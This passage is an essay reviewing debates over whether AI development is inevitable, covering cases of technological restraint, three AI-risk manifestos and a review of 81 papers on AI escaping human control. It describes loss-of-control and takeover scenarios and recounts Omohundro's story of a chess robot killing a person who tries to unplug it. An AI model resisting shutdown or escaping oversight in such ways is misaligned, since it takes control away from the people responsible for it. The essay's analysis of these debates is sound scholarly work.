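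This doesn't show that individuals can make a lasting change to the direction of technology. Small differences grow into large ones only if nothing counteracts them, and often something does. If Bell's lawyer hadn't filed his telephone patent application on 14 February 1876, the world would still have had the telephone from Elisha Gray, whose lawyer filed a caveat for one the same day.

Drago's examples from AI are more relevant. Google published its research on the transformer, the design behind current language models, although keeping it secret might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a non-profit whose wealthy donors did not expect a return. Drago thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer. Nobody can check that estimate, but if a few people's choices can speed up a technology by years, other choices can presumably delay it by as much.

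Agreements between rivals are a more serious problem for the Mechanize argument. Barnett and colleagues list several failed attempts at control. Catholic monarchs tried to censor printing, Britain banned exports of industrial machinery, and the United States classified strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s, a policy that collapsed within five years. In each case, one government or a few tried to withhold something that many others wanted. The failures are therefore weak evidence about a restriction that the main rivals all support.

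Even a single country has sometimes controlled a technology for a long time. China kept silk production from spreading westward for centuries, although anyone who learned the secret could have made a fortune. Silkworms and skills were easier for its emperors to guard than software would be for a modern government.

Over history, people have learned to cooperate on a much larger scale, and AI might help them go further. But states and international law took centuries to develop, while AI companies release new models every few months. Full automation is inevitable only if rivals fail to agree, but they may not agree in time.

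### Maas's list of paths untaken

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has collected about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, restrained or abandoned a technology, though he says many still need much more investigation. He discussed some of them in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay on whether restraint might be possible for AI.

In some of these cases nobody decided to hold anything back. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for five thousand years, until 1733, apparently because no one had thought of it. English inventors and investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Neural networks, the basis of current AI, may have arrived decades late because early funding and hardware favoured a rival approach based on explicit rules. These delays count against the claim that invention follows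 quickly once the prerequisites exist, but they are not evidence that people can hold back a technology on purpose.

Maas also describes technologies that people deliberately held back. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet. The United States gave up a plan to improve radio communication by putting half a billion copper needles into orbit. In the early 1990s the Pentagon's research agency ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

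The obvious objection is that many of these technologies were not very good. Communications satellites did the needles' job better, and attempts to build thinking machines had not yet succeeded. Maas says that electric cars lost their share of the American market in the early twentieth century because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. Culture may have played a part, but the batteries of the time stored far less energy than a tank of petrol, which would have bothered anyone who wanted to tour.

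In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas accepts that some projects ended because people thought they were unworkable or too expensive. But he adds that when a government gives up a promising technology, observers often wrongly assume that it was never viable and that the government would otherwise have raced to develop it. Successful restraint is also easy to miss because weapons that were never built are less well known than those that arms control failed to stop.

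These are good reasons to think the list is incomplete, but they don't show how common restraint is. The list has the same weakness as Merton's 261 simultaneous discoveries, because nobody has counted the comparable technologies that people did build. Asking whether the technology worked in particular cases, and whether anyone really wanted it, is more useful.

### Nuclear weapons, radioactive dust and human clones

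Barnett and colleagues call nuclear weapons the true test of whether people can control technology, since nothing else comes close to their power. They note that many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. But Maas points out that countries undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there would be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, but there are nine today.

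South Africa is the hardest case for the view that people only give up weak technologies. Its government secretly built six nuclear bombs, then dismantled them around 1990 and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. None of its neighbours had such weapons. But the threat that had led South Africa to build them was fading, because the Cold War was ending and Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola. The white government also knew that it might soon hand over power. Several other countries that gave up their nuclear programmes had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them.

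So a country can renounce a uniquely powerful weapon, at least when it feels safe enough. That is a real exception to the third step if the step is about what each country must do, but a much smaller one if the question is whether the world will have the technology at all. No country's restraint stopped others from building nuclear weapons, and the knowledge of how to make them has not been lost.

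Radiological weapons, or "death dust", spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all explored them and gave them up, despite the bitter rivalry between the Americans and the Soviets. This is weak evidence against Barnett and colleagues, who already accept that people can do without a technology when they have a good substitute. Each of the three countries had or was developing nuclear bombs, which were far more destructive.

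The Mechanize essay describes only human cloning as an apparent "genuine counterexample". In the late 1990s, many people expected it very soon. Karpf's *the myth of technological inevitability* describes a March 1998 magazine cover on which a blonde child announces that she is a clone born in 1999. Scientists had cloned a sheep by then. Many countries went on to ban human cloning, and nobody has yet produced a confirmed human clone.

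Barnett and colleagues respond that even a mature cloning technology would take decades or centuries to give its users a real advantage over competitors, and that a single generation is too short to judge. The first point is reasonable, since a clone has to grow up before it can work, although a patient government might see great value in copying its best scientists. They could have added that cloning often fails in animals and that most people who want children have other ways to have them, so moral objections mattered but did not have to overcome much demand.

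Their second point helps their case less. A delay of a generation, though perhaps short in the history of technology, would be very valuable to anyone who hopes to make AI safer before it takes over most work. It would also let many of today's workers retire first.

### Delay, regulation and abandonment

In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy borrows a thought experiment from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again. Clancy asks whether a second run of human history would produce the same technologies. This is a question about *path dependence*, the extent to which early events determine later outcomes.

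Clancy thinks path dependence is probably strong. Inventors make new technologies partly by combining old ones, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. A hundred components can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. People explore only a small part of this space, somewhat haphazardly, and a technology that gets an early lead by accident tends to attract more money and talent. But only a few combinations may be useful, the laws of nature are the same for everyone, and inventors, unlike evolution, can look ahead. Clancy therefore suspects that major technologies would appear eventually in any run of history, but that policy could strongly affect their timing, order and details.

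If he is right, Barnett and colleagues are right about "roughly the same technologies" but wrong that these arrive in the same order and the same way. The order matters a great deal for AI. A future in which researchers find reliable ways to correct powerful systems before companies deploy them widely would be very different from one in which they do so only afterwards, even if both contained the same inventions.

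The evidence that technologies can be *delayed* is strong. Cloning has been delayed for a generation, and many of Maas's other examples were delayed for longer, though often by accident. Barnett and colleagues do not dispute that delay is possible, but they think it unimportant, which is a judgement about costs and benefits rather than history.

*Regulation of use* also has good support. The United States restricted nuclear power heavily while keeping its reactors running. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although the United States and the Soviet Union each built many thousands of them. Such regulation could matter for automation even if nobody can prevent the development of the underlying AI. A legislature that could not stop companies from building a capable artificial judge could still require that human judges decide criminal cases. This would put its country at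 a disadvantage if competitors did not do the same, but countries live with many such disadvantages without collapsing.

*Permanent abandonment* by the whole world has much less evidence behind it. Individual countries have given up nuclear weapons for decades, but Maas has no clear case in which every country gave up a working technology that offered a large advantage and had no substitute. Biological weapons show how difficult this is. The United States renounced them in 1969, and most countries later joined a treaty banning them, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly expanded its programme. Nobody, including Maas, could prove that an abandonment was permanent, because someone might later revive the technology.

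Maas does not expect restraint to be easy for AI. In the past, restraint was easier when a technology needed many years of work before it earned any money, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He thought in August 2022 that these conditions were absent or weaker for AI. ChatGPT came out three months later, and companies now earn billions from systems that fall well short of full automation, so developers no longer have to wait for revenue. Maas regarded restraint as a backup strategy to have ready in case AI proves too dangerous to continue.

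The record is therefore more encouraging for people who want to pause AI or limit its uses than for those who want the world to give it up for good. It also suggests that a pause in one country would do little unless its rivals also paused.

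## Three manifestos on AI risk compared

Barnett and colleagues call full automation inevitable and want it to come sooner. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue that people who fear AI, people who want more of it and people who study the harm it already does all describe its course as predetermined. They also argue that governments have built this assumption into policy.

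Ninell Oldenburg works on the philosophy of AI at the University of Copenhagen, and Gleb Papyshev studies government at Lingnan University in Hong Kong. They chose one text to represent each of three camps. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), represents those who worry about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. MIRI is a non-profit that has worked on the dangers of superintelligence for more than 20 years. Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) represents the "accelerationists", who want faster technological progress and fewer rules. The 2022 research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded by Timnit Gebru, represents critics of AI's present harms.

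Oldenburg and Papyshev compared the texts on four dimensions: the future each describes, its social order and values, the role it gives to science and technology, and "determinism vs. agency". For the last, they asked whether a text depicts AI's development as inevitable or leaves "space for human agency in shaping its trajectory", and whether it stresses leadership, innovation or regulation as ways to shape AI's direction. They did not separately ask whether people could control AI systems once they exist, a question that matters a great deal for reading MIRI.

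### MIRI and the off switch

MIRI expects AI to far surpass human ability soon after matching it. An AI that can finish long, difficult tasks has to pursue its goals persistently, much as the chess program Stockfish keeps playing to win whatever its opponent does. Developers train such systems instead of designing them part by part, so they cannot reliably choose the systems' goals. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would treat people as obstacles or use up the resources they need to live. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond aggressively and soon.

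MIRI argues that only governments acting together can prevent this. If a cautious company stops, a reckless one can still continue, and rules in the United States and a few allied countries would not be enough. MIRI therefore wants an "off switch" for advanced AI development. Governments would track the hardware, confine the work to a limited number of monitored sites and decide in advance who can order a shutdown. They could then ban superintelligence at least until scientists agreed that it could be built safely.

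Oldenburg and Papyshev describe this as technocratic, which is fair for the off switch. But MIRI also appeals to the public on its *Take Action* page, on the grounds that politicians respond to voters.

More importantly, they misread MIRI as saying that governments or laboratories that control a superintelligence would gain immense power for a short time. MIRI denies that anyone would control it, warning that whoever builds an artificial superintelligence (ASI) does not have one; "rather, the ASI has you". MIRI thinks safe methods exist in principle but could take several generations of researchers to find. It therefore holds that people cannot control a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods, but can control whether to build one.

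### Andreessen and the techno-capital machine

Andreessen looks forward to a world in which physical goods are as cheap as pencils and at least 50 billion people live on Earth, with others on distant planets. He expects this world to come from the "techno-capital machine", the writer Nick Land's term for technology combined with markets. In his account, inventions lower prices, people spend what they save on new things, and that spending funds further invention. He thinks AI speeds up this cycle because it is a "universal problem solver".

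Inventors and entrepreneurs are the people who matter in this future, and Andreessen wants them to build more and everyone else to stop obstructing them. He describes a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology and lists "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among its slogans, which covers both of the other camps. If someone dies because people slowed the development of AI that could have saved them, he considers that "a form of murder". Andreessen is a venture capitalist, so he has money at stake in this argument. His firm still promotes the argument, and on 1 January 2026 it reissued the podcast episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discussed the manifesto.

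Andreessen has no doubts about human control over systems. People "will always be the masters of technology", he writes, and "All the machines work for us." Yet he also accepts that it is "undoubtedly true" that technology removes choice from people's lives as machines make decisions for them. He thinks the freedom that comes with wealth more than makes up for this. That may be so, but it doesn't show that people will remain in control, and he gives no reason to think that much more capable machines will stay under human control.

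### DAIR and the right to refuse

DAIR's research philosophy is mostly about how researchers should treat the people they study. Researchers should spend years building trust, pay participants for their time, and put a community's needs ahead of deadlines and publications. Its larger aim is to help communities that AI serves badly to "refuse, interrogate, and reshape AI systems".

DAIR wants people to imagine better futures, including some "that today seem impossible", but does not describe one in particular. Its 2024 illustrated booklet, *Towards truly community-centered research*, turns this philosophy into questions for researchers to ask themselves, such as "Whose imagination are we living in?"

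For DAIR, the people who can act are the communities themselves, researchers who work with them, and organised labour, which it gives "a key role" in curbing harmful systems. DAIR's *Need-based design of AI systems* recommends building small systems for specific tasks, and only after researchers have found out what a community needs, which will sometimes mean building nothing. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, DAIR is the only one of the three to make refusal central. MIRI's proposed ban is also a refusal, but of a single technology that does not yet exist.

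DAIR explicitly rejects inevitability, describing itself as "rooted in the belief that AI is not inevitable, its harms are preventable". In the DAIR booklet, Gebru complains that people have come to see AI as "both inevitable and beyond our control". Her complaint challenges both the idea that AI's development is predetermined and the idea that people are powerless to control AI systems.

### What Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude

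Oldenburg and Papyshev nevertheless find that "all narratives employ deterministic framings of AI risk". They call MIRI fatalistic because it considers disaster virtually certain without drastic action. They say Andreessen rejects determinism in theory but treats free markets and new technology as the only way to prosper and every alternative as doomed. They attribute a "societal determinism" to DAIR, in which AI will keep reproducing inequality unless people organise against it.

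They argue that in each manifesto the future depends on one radical intervention at a critical moment, and that policymakers who accept this will overlook more moderate options. They would rather have governments experiment and learn from AI's observed effects.

The study's discussion of determinism quotes only the phrase "off-switch" from the three texts, so readers who want to check the finding have to read the originals.

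### Inevitability claims and conditional warnings

An engineer who tells a town that the river will flood it unless it raises its embankment is giving a conditional warning, not claiming that the flood is inevitable. If she is sincere, she thinks a higher embankment would help and that the town can build one. A hard determinist has to deny at least one of these claims.

A text that uses the word "unless" can still be determinist. To tell whether it is, a reader has to ask whether its writer thinks people can take the action it calls for. If the town has no money and the flood is due tomorrow, the engineer's sentence may still be true, but the flood is certain.

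MIRI's warning is conditional by this test. One of its headings is "Catastrophe can be averted via a sufficiently aggressive policy response", and MIRI describes what governments would have to do. Its 90 percent figure is also an estimate of what happens if governments do not take those steps. Oldenburg and Papyshev include this condition in their summary but still call the view deterministic.

MIRI is gloomy about whether governments will act, but it does not think failure is inevitable. It calls a worldwide ban "a large ask", and thinks it "extremely unlikely" that the world has the generations that safety research might need. By July 2026 it was saying that its own efforts had "failed to prevent the current emergency". Yet it still tells readers that "Our survival depends on delaying the creation of ASI", and it would have no reason to ask for a delay if it thought the outcome was fixed.

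Andreessen is harder to classify. He does describe some developments as inevitable, as when he writes that the techno-capital machine "never ends, but instead spirals continuously upward". Jones (2023), who covered the manifesto for Fortune, took him to mean that settling other planets was a matter of "when", not "if".

But he defines accelerationism as the "conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", and says its purpose is "to ensure" that the spiral continues, which would be unnecessary if the spiral could not stop. He writes that AI can save lives "if we let it". He also laments that the United States never built the 1,000 nuclear power plants that President Nixon called for, and adds that it can do so "anytime we decide we want to". He thinks people stopped a very useful technology and could choose to revive it, which is hard to reconcile with determinism. He also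 quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who says that the future is "open, not predetermined".

In most of the manifesto, therefore, Andreessen promises abundance only conditionally and warns that societies will stagnate if they lose their nerve. He thinks his side could lose, whereas the Mechanize founders consider the outcome certain and only want to hasten it. His one firm guarantee is that people will remain in charge of their machines, a prediction about systems that affirms human control instead of denying it.

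The finding of determinism does not hold for DAIR at all. DAIR may well believe that AI will serve the powerful if nobody resists, but Oldenburg and Papyshev quote no passage in which it predicts this, and the prediction would still be a conditional warning. Their own conclusion, that effective governance of AI "requires explicitly rejecting deterministic narratives", is also a conditional warning, because it implies that governance will go wrong unless policymakers reject those narratives. If this reasoning makes DAIR determinist, it makes Oldenburg and Papyshev determinist too, and the label would seem to apply to almost anyone.

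### Whether a softer determinism rescues the finding

Oldenburg and Papyshev also offer a weaker version of their claim, that all three groups think the future is predetermined if "left unchecked or unaltered by their prescribed interventions". This is true of the three texts, but any warning assumes something about what will happen if nobody acts. A doctor who says that an infection will kill the patient without antibiotics makes the same kind of assumption.

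The "soft" determinism that STS scholars discuss, which leaves people some choice, is more useful. MIRI's account fits it fairly well. MIRI describes a race that no company can stop by dropping out alone, but that governments could stop together. This account is close to Dafoe's theory of competition.

Andreessen fits too, though mainly because he accepts determinism's other claim, that technology is the main cause of social change. He thinks that technology may be the only cause of economic growth, that everything good follows from growth, and that a country's military and cultural strength depend on technology. Oldenburg and Papyshev asked only about AI's own development under "determinism vs. agency". Asking about this other claim would have given them a better case against him.

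Even a soft version of technological determinism does not fit DAIR. *Position* (2025), a paper that urges AI researchers to start from people's needs, follows the scholar Kline in defining technological determinism as the view that technology changes society by itself, "unaffected by social pressures and constructs". DAIR holds nearly the opposite view, that social power shapes technology, which is much closer to social constructivism. If someone held that view so rigidly that reform seemed hopeless, it could reasonably be called "societal determinism", but that is a different doctrine.

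The critique's complaint about narrow options holds up best. Andreessen writes that societies, "like sharks, grow or die", which leaves no room for a country that wants growth in medicine and strict rules for facial recognition. MIRI presents the choice as a ban or probable extinction. A minister who accepted either view would have little interest in pilot schemes or gradual regulation.

MIRI, though, argues for its stark choice. It considers funding a crash programme of safety research, using AI systems to make other AI systems safe, and trying to deceive a superintelligence into behaving well, and explains why it expects each to fail. Showing that MIRI has ruled out too much would require assessing this technical case, which Oldenburg and Papyshev do not do. They do reply to people who worry about catastrophic risk that most AI failures so far have been observable and correctable, as early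 nuclear accidents were. But they concede that this comparison is contested, because MIRI's central claim is that nobody would get a second try.

### How much three texts can show

The members of this camp disagree too much for one text to represent them all. MIRI quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who suggested telling governments that there was a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and later said he thought the risk was above 50 percent. It also cites Jan Leike, a former safety leader at OpenAI, who put the probability of such a catastrophe between 10 and 90 percent. A document by either of them would probably have been much less fatalistic.

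The choice of text matters just as much for the accelerationists. The Mechanize essay would have supported the finding far better than Andreessen's manifesto does, but it appeared too late for the study.

The texts also have different purposes. MIRI argued at length for a policy, and Andreessen wrote a creed with dozens of sentences that begin "We believe". DAIR wrote research guidelines, and it had little reason to forecast the course of AI in guidelines about paying participants. A statement of DAIR's views on regulation would have made a fairer comparison.

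Oldenburg and Papyshev do not say whether they read the texts separately and compared their judgements, or what rule they used to decide that a passage was deterministic. These omissions matter because the category is not obvious. A reader who separates warnings from inevitability claims will classify MIRI differently from one who does not. They also set out to investigate how the three groups "construct AI's future as inevitable", which assumes part of the answer. They reasonably describe the result as a snapshot, but their conclusions about whole camps go further than that.

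Their account of the critical camp also seems to contradict itself. They write that its scholars suggest harm is so deeply embedded in AI that governance is futile. A few lines later they call the camp "pro-regulation" and credit it with influencing the European Union's AI Act, though scholars who thought governance was futile would have little reason to seek regulation.

### Determinism in the policies of six jurisdictions

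Oldenburg and Papyshev then look for the same assumptions in government policy. They find a "subtle determinism" in the EU's AI Act because it sorts AI systems into risk categories in advance, as if a system's risks stayed the same wherever people used it. They view the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute more favorably. They think it assumes that models will keep getting more powerful, but they approve of its attention to evidence and to present harms as well as catastrophes.

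In the United States, President Biden's 2023 order set a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations to trigger regulation. They object that this equates size with danger and neglects how people use a model. They read President Trump's January 2025 order as a turn towards accelerationism, in which rules are mainly an obstacle to national supremacy.

They also find that Brazil's government treats AI as a precondition for economic progress, Russia's as a strategic asset that will reduce dependence on Western platforms, and China's as essential to modernisation and social stability.

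"Deterministic" changes its meaning in some of these examples. In the European case and in Biden's order, it means that officials think they can predict which systems will be dangerous. Legislators who adopt a fire code also rely on predictions, about which buildings are likely to burn, and they adopt it because they think they can prevent fires. Oldenburg and Papyshev are right that an apparently low-risk system can do serious harm in an unexpected setting, but this shows that a forecast can be wrong, which doesn't make it determinist. Their readings of Brazil, Russia and China stay closer to the usual meaning, and their reading of China agrees with what Bareis and Katzenbach found.

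The link between the manifestos and these policies is weaker still. Oldenburg and Papyshev write that the visions of MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR "increasingly materialise in policy architectures", but concede that it is "unclear how exactly these ideas enter the policymakers' imaginaries". They cite a 2025 version of *The Problem*, which came after Biden signed his order in 2023 and the EU adopted its act in 2024. China's government published its national plan in 2017, before any of the three texts. The camps' ideas are older than these documents, so they may have had some influence, but officials could also have reached similar conclusions by watching rival countries.

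Oldenburg and Papyshev suggest that researchers interview the people involved. These interviews could cover the groups' contacts with policymakers, since MIRI works to inform policymakers about superintelligence and DAIR has pressed legislators about the exploitation of workers. Researchers could also compare drafts of a law from before and after a meeting with either group, and check whether the changes match what the group asked for.

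American policy has also changed since the study appeared. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting the release of the most advanced models. Export controls made two of Anthropic's models unavailable for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. The restrictions affected who could use finished models but did not stop companies from training new ones. Still, an administration that had described AI as a race it must win held back its own country's leading competitors. Its rhetoric limited its options less than Oldenburg and Papyshev had feared.

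## Eighty-one papers on AI beyond human control

Oldenburg and Papyshev chose one text to represent everyone who worries about existential risk. *AI Going Rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews 81 academic papers on the possibility that AI escapes human control, and examines what they take for granted. It concludes that most of the papers treat AI's progress as a given and that policymakers should not prioritize the futures they describe.

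Most of the papers are about control over AI systems, while the charge of determinism is about control over AI's development. A paper can therefore be right about controlling the systems and still be open to criticism for how it treats their development.

### From 233 records to 81 papers

On 27 September 2024, Bareis and colleagues searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic publications. They looked for texts that mention AI together with "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" or "human extinction", or that mention "rogue" or uncontrollable AI. The search produced 233 records, or 188 without duplicates. They kept 110 after reading the abstracts and 81 after reading the full texts. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the 81 papers, using a shared coding sheet, and the team published the full list of papers.

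They asked how each paper defines AI and connects it with existential risk, how it handles time and probability, and which social and material conditions it discusses.

They restricted the search to these databases because they expected indexed journals to hold authors to high standards of argument. If they were right, any weaknesses they found would be in the best-argued part of the debate.

But the search terms partly shaped the result. Bareis and colleagues criticise the papers for dramatic wording such as "existential" and "going rogue", but they had searched for "existential risk" and "rogue AI". Papers on the same problem in drier language, for example on whether an operator can correct a trained system, might not appear in the sample. Bareis and colleagues also describe their findings with words such as "many" and "a considerable proportion", without saying how many of the 81 papers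 they mean.

### Comparing machines with people

Many of the papers define AI by comparing it with people. Some start from the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. Others cite victories at chess or Go, or scores on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems. One of the hardest benchmarks is called Humanity's Last Exam. Bareis and colleagues object that these comparisons present AI as a rival that humanity must either beat or lose to. They also doubt that success in a narrow test is good evidence of general ability.

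Many of the papers link the loss of control to consciousness, self-awareness or free will. Saavedra-Rivano divides the future into the periods before and after AI becomes self-conscious. Harvey expects AI to develop motives once it becomes aware of its "own mortality". Bareis and colleagues complain that such authors don't explain how better calculation would produce consciousness, a question that philosophers and neuroscientists have debated for decades. These authors also tend to switch from "AI" to "AGI" at this point without defining the new term. The quotations support this criticism well.

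A few papers don't rely on a definition of AI. Bajgar and Horenovsky start from the things people want to protect, such as life, personal security and property. Under their approach, a regulator can ask whether a cleaning robot could hurt someone without first deciding whether the robot is intelligent.

### Dates and percentages

Many of the papers give dates or probabilities for future AI developments. Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Turchin puts the chance of AGI within the next few years at 5 percent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that language agents (AI systems built around language models) could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe to about 0.05 percent. Several authors cite a survey in which experts gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2061.

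Bareis and colleagues think such figures make a guess look like a measurement and the person offering it look like an expert. This is a fair criticism of the 0.05 percent figure. Nobody has data on how often AGI causes a catastrophe, so the figure can only be as good as its assumptions, and its second decimal place suggests false precision.

But a numerical forecast, such as a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2061, has an advantage over a vague warning of a "looming threat" because later events can count as evidence against it. Armstrong and Sotala, whose paper is also in the sample, studied how people predict AI and stressed how uncertain those predictions are.

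Other authors expect control to disappear suddenly. Torres describes AGI as perhaps "a momentary flash" between AI below human level and superintelligence. Yudkowsky suggests that clear evidence that AGI is coming might appear only in the last two years before it arrives. Bareis and colleagues reply that such claims make readers feel they have very little time to act. They probably do, but that doesn't show whether the warning is true.

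### Chips, money and companies

The answer to the third question surprised the reviewers most. They write that "almost no contribution" deals properly with the conditions AI development depends on, including chips, data centres, investment, companies and politics. They had expected some authors to start from, for example, the struggle between countries over chips or the risk of a financial bubble.

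They found a few exceptions. Thorstad argues that limited resources and the laws of physics will constrain the growth of AI. Leggett compares a superintelligence to the corporate economy, which already manipulates people to earn a return on capital. Singler examines how stories about an AI apocalypse affect the way people see themselves.

The criticism matters because advanced AI needs expensive chips and a lot of electricity. Anyone who predicts decades of progress is also predicting that investors and governments will keep paying for it, even if they don't say so.

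However, the review contains more exceptions than it counts. It reports that Turchin links the chance of a breakthrough to the number of researchers, and so to money and attention. It also cites a paper by Cremer and Whittlestone on early warning signs for the "democratic governance of AI". Neither work analyses the chip industry, but the judgement of "almost no contribution" depends on how much discussion the reviewers required.

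### Is it determinism to leave people out?

Bareis and colleagues call the literature determinist because the papers present AI as an independent agent whose abilities simply keep growing. This view reflects the first of determinism's two claims, that technology develops by its own logic.

But a paper can leave something out without denying it. An engineer who calculates whether a dam would survive an earthquake may never mention who paid for the dam, but she still knows that people chose to build it. To show that a paper is determinist, a reviewer has to find out whether its author thinks people could have stopped or changed the technology. The review does not report this for each paper.

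Some of its examples suggest the opposite. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini favour language agents because they think this kind of AI is safer, which assumes that developers can choose which kind to build. Yampolskiy complains that most advanced AI projects have no built-in safety mechanisms, which would be pointless if nobody could add them. Bareis and colleagues observe that numerical forecasts put pressure on readers to act. Like other conditional warnings, this pressure makes sense only if action could help.

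Dung's prediction is better evidence for the charge, because he argues that disempowerment *will* happen by a certain date. Jilk is a less clear case. He describes an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI repeatedly improves itself, as a process that people usually regard as unstoppable. That claim is about a system that already exists, so people might be unable to stop the process once it began but still able to choose not to start it.

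### A checklist for readers

The review turns its findings into what it calls a heuristic, a set of questions for policymakers, analysts and academics. They include:

- Does the author infer AI's progress from games and benchmarks?
- Does the subject change from AI to AGI, and what is supposed to turn one into the other?
- What would prove that people had lost control?
- Does the author expect growth to be linear, exponential or dependent on circumstances?
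- Does the author discuss ownership, infrastructure and regulation?
- Does the author, or the author's organisation, gain from drawing attention to AI?

These are useful questions, and they work equally well on optimists. Altman's essay on the "Intelligence Age" would do poorly on several of them.

The reviewers do not always apply the last one carefully themselves. They write that ties between Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance helped bring the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policymaking. It is odd to credit Andreessen with promoting that agenda, because he dismisses "existential risk" in his manifesto as a slogan of technology's enemies.

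A larger problem is that none of the questions assesses whether an argument is sound. One paper in the sample, by Alfonseca and colleagues, argues from the theory of computation that nobody could guarantee that a superintelligence would stay contained. It would do badly on the questions about ownership and infrastructure, but its argument does not depend on who owns the data centres.

The review's conclusion also goes further than its evidence. Bareis and colleagues call loss-of-control futures "wishful worries", meaning problems that would be nice to have compared with the real ones of the present. Their evidence shows that many authors argue badly for these futures, which is a reason to distrust those authors but not evidence that the futures are unlikely. The reviewers themselves say that nobody can prove or disprove them.

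### Sociotechnical blindness

*Reframing AI Discourse* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2017), one of the dissenting papers in the sample, uses the term *sociotechnical blindness* for the problem the reviewers found, the failure to see the people and decisions that every AI system depends on.

Johnson and Verdicchio distinguish a program from an AI system. A share-trading program is only lines of code, but the system also includes the exchange, the companies whose shares it trades, the staff who run the computers and the investors who want to make money. Their companion essay, *AI Anxiety*, compares stories of a world run by AI alone to a stock exchange on which bots keep trading after everyone has lost interest in money. People will have to decide what research to fund, what hardware to build and where to install it, so "no future development is inevitable simply from the nature of computation".

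They think the word "autonomy" causes much of the fear. In a person it means the freedom to choose, but in a machine it means only that the machine determines what to do while running, based on what it detects, without asking anyone. For example, a garden-watering robot with a moisture sensor is more autonomous than a timer. Its owner can't predict which flower bed it will water next, but the robot has no wishes.

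Johnson and Verdicchio apply this to a story by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which a chess-playing robot kills a person who tries to unplug it, because it can't win at chess if it is switched off. They ask who put the knife in the robot's hand. They argue that a robot can do only what its parts and program allow, so a robot vacuum cleaner will never climb the walls. Even Microsoft's Twitter bot, which learned racial slurs from users, did not learn to use internet banking.

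This argument about limits is weaker now than it was in 2017, when most AI programs did one job. Developers now give AI agents a computer and an internet connection and let them write and run their own programs. Such an agent could reach a bank's website without anyone having planned it, so people can no longer predict much about what it will do from what its hardware and software allow.

The argument about responsibility has held up much better, because someone decided to give the agent those tools. Johnson and Verdicchio also accept that people can lose control. In *AI Anxiety* they write that "Inadequately bounded AI can go out of human control", and that switching it off will have worse consequences as people come to depend on it. They think the anxiety should be about those who decide when a system has been tested enough. They firmly believe that humans control AI's development, but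 have real doubts about human control over the systems themselves.

### Catastrophes that nobody resists

Newer scenarios cover society in more detail. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues describe AI slowly replacing people in the economy, culture and government until institutions no longer serve human interests. Kasirzadeh imagines manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption slowly accumulating until society collapses.

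In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that these scenarios are still determinist, because people in them hardly fight back. Both include only feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks a realistic scenario would also include feedback that slows AI down, as when workers who lose their jobs organise against the companies that replaced them. A model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, in which AI improves itself without limit, is an even clearer example of determinism. They state that it assumes "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources.

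Jedlička points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He sees early signs of similar resistance in hunger strikes against AI companies and in the American screenwriters' campaign for rules on AI. Workers who face replacement by AI are often highly skilled, so he thinks they may organise more effectively than earlier groups. He also expects the outcome to differ between the United States, Europe and China, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a "global and permanent" loss of influence.

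Predictions can also change what they predict. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička thinks warnings about AI could have the opposite effect, by provoking people into preventing what the warnings describe. He calls it a *social singularity* when the reaction to expected AI becomes strong enough to redirect AI's development, possibly before the technology arrives.

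His history shows that people often resist new technology, but it offers less evidence that they succeed. He accepts that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and British manufacturers went on to mechanise the textile industry. He also notes that Kulveit and colleagues expect security forces equipped with AI to hold back a revolution, so their scenario does include resistance, though briefly. Past governments needed soldiers and workers who could refuse to obey, and a government with very capable machines would need far fewer of them.

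Jedlička's critique makes the future look less certain, but he does not rule out the worst outcomes or claim that resistance would save anyone. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, that suppressed unrest could strengthen those in power, and that people could permanently lose control of AI even without a conflict.

### What the search left out

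Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their two databases do not contain every view in the field, and suggest that critics of existential-risk research publish elsewhere. Many people who take the risk seriously also publish elsewhere. The review cites an earlier survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy, who found that blogs, books and other texts without peer review dominated the debate. AI laboratories publish their own reports, and much of the argument takes place on internet forums.

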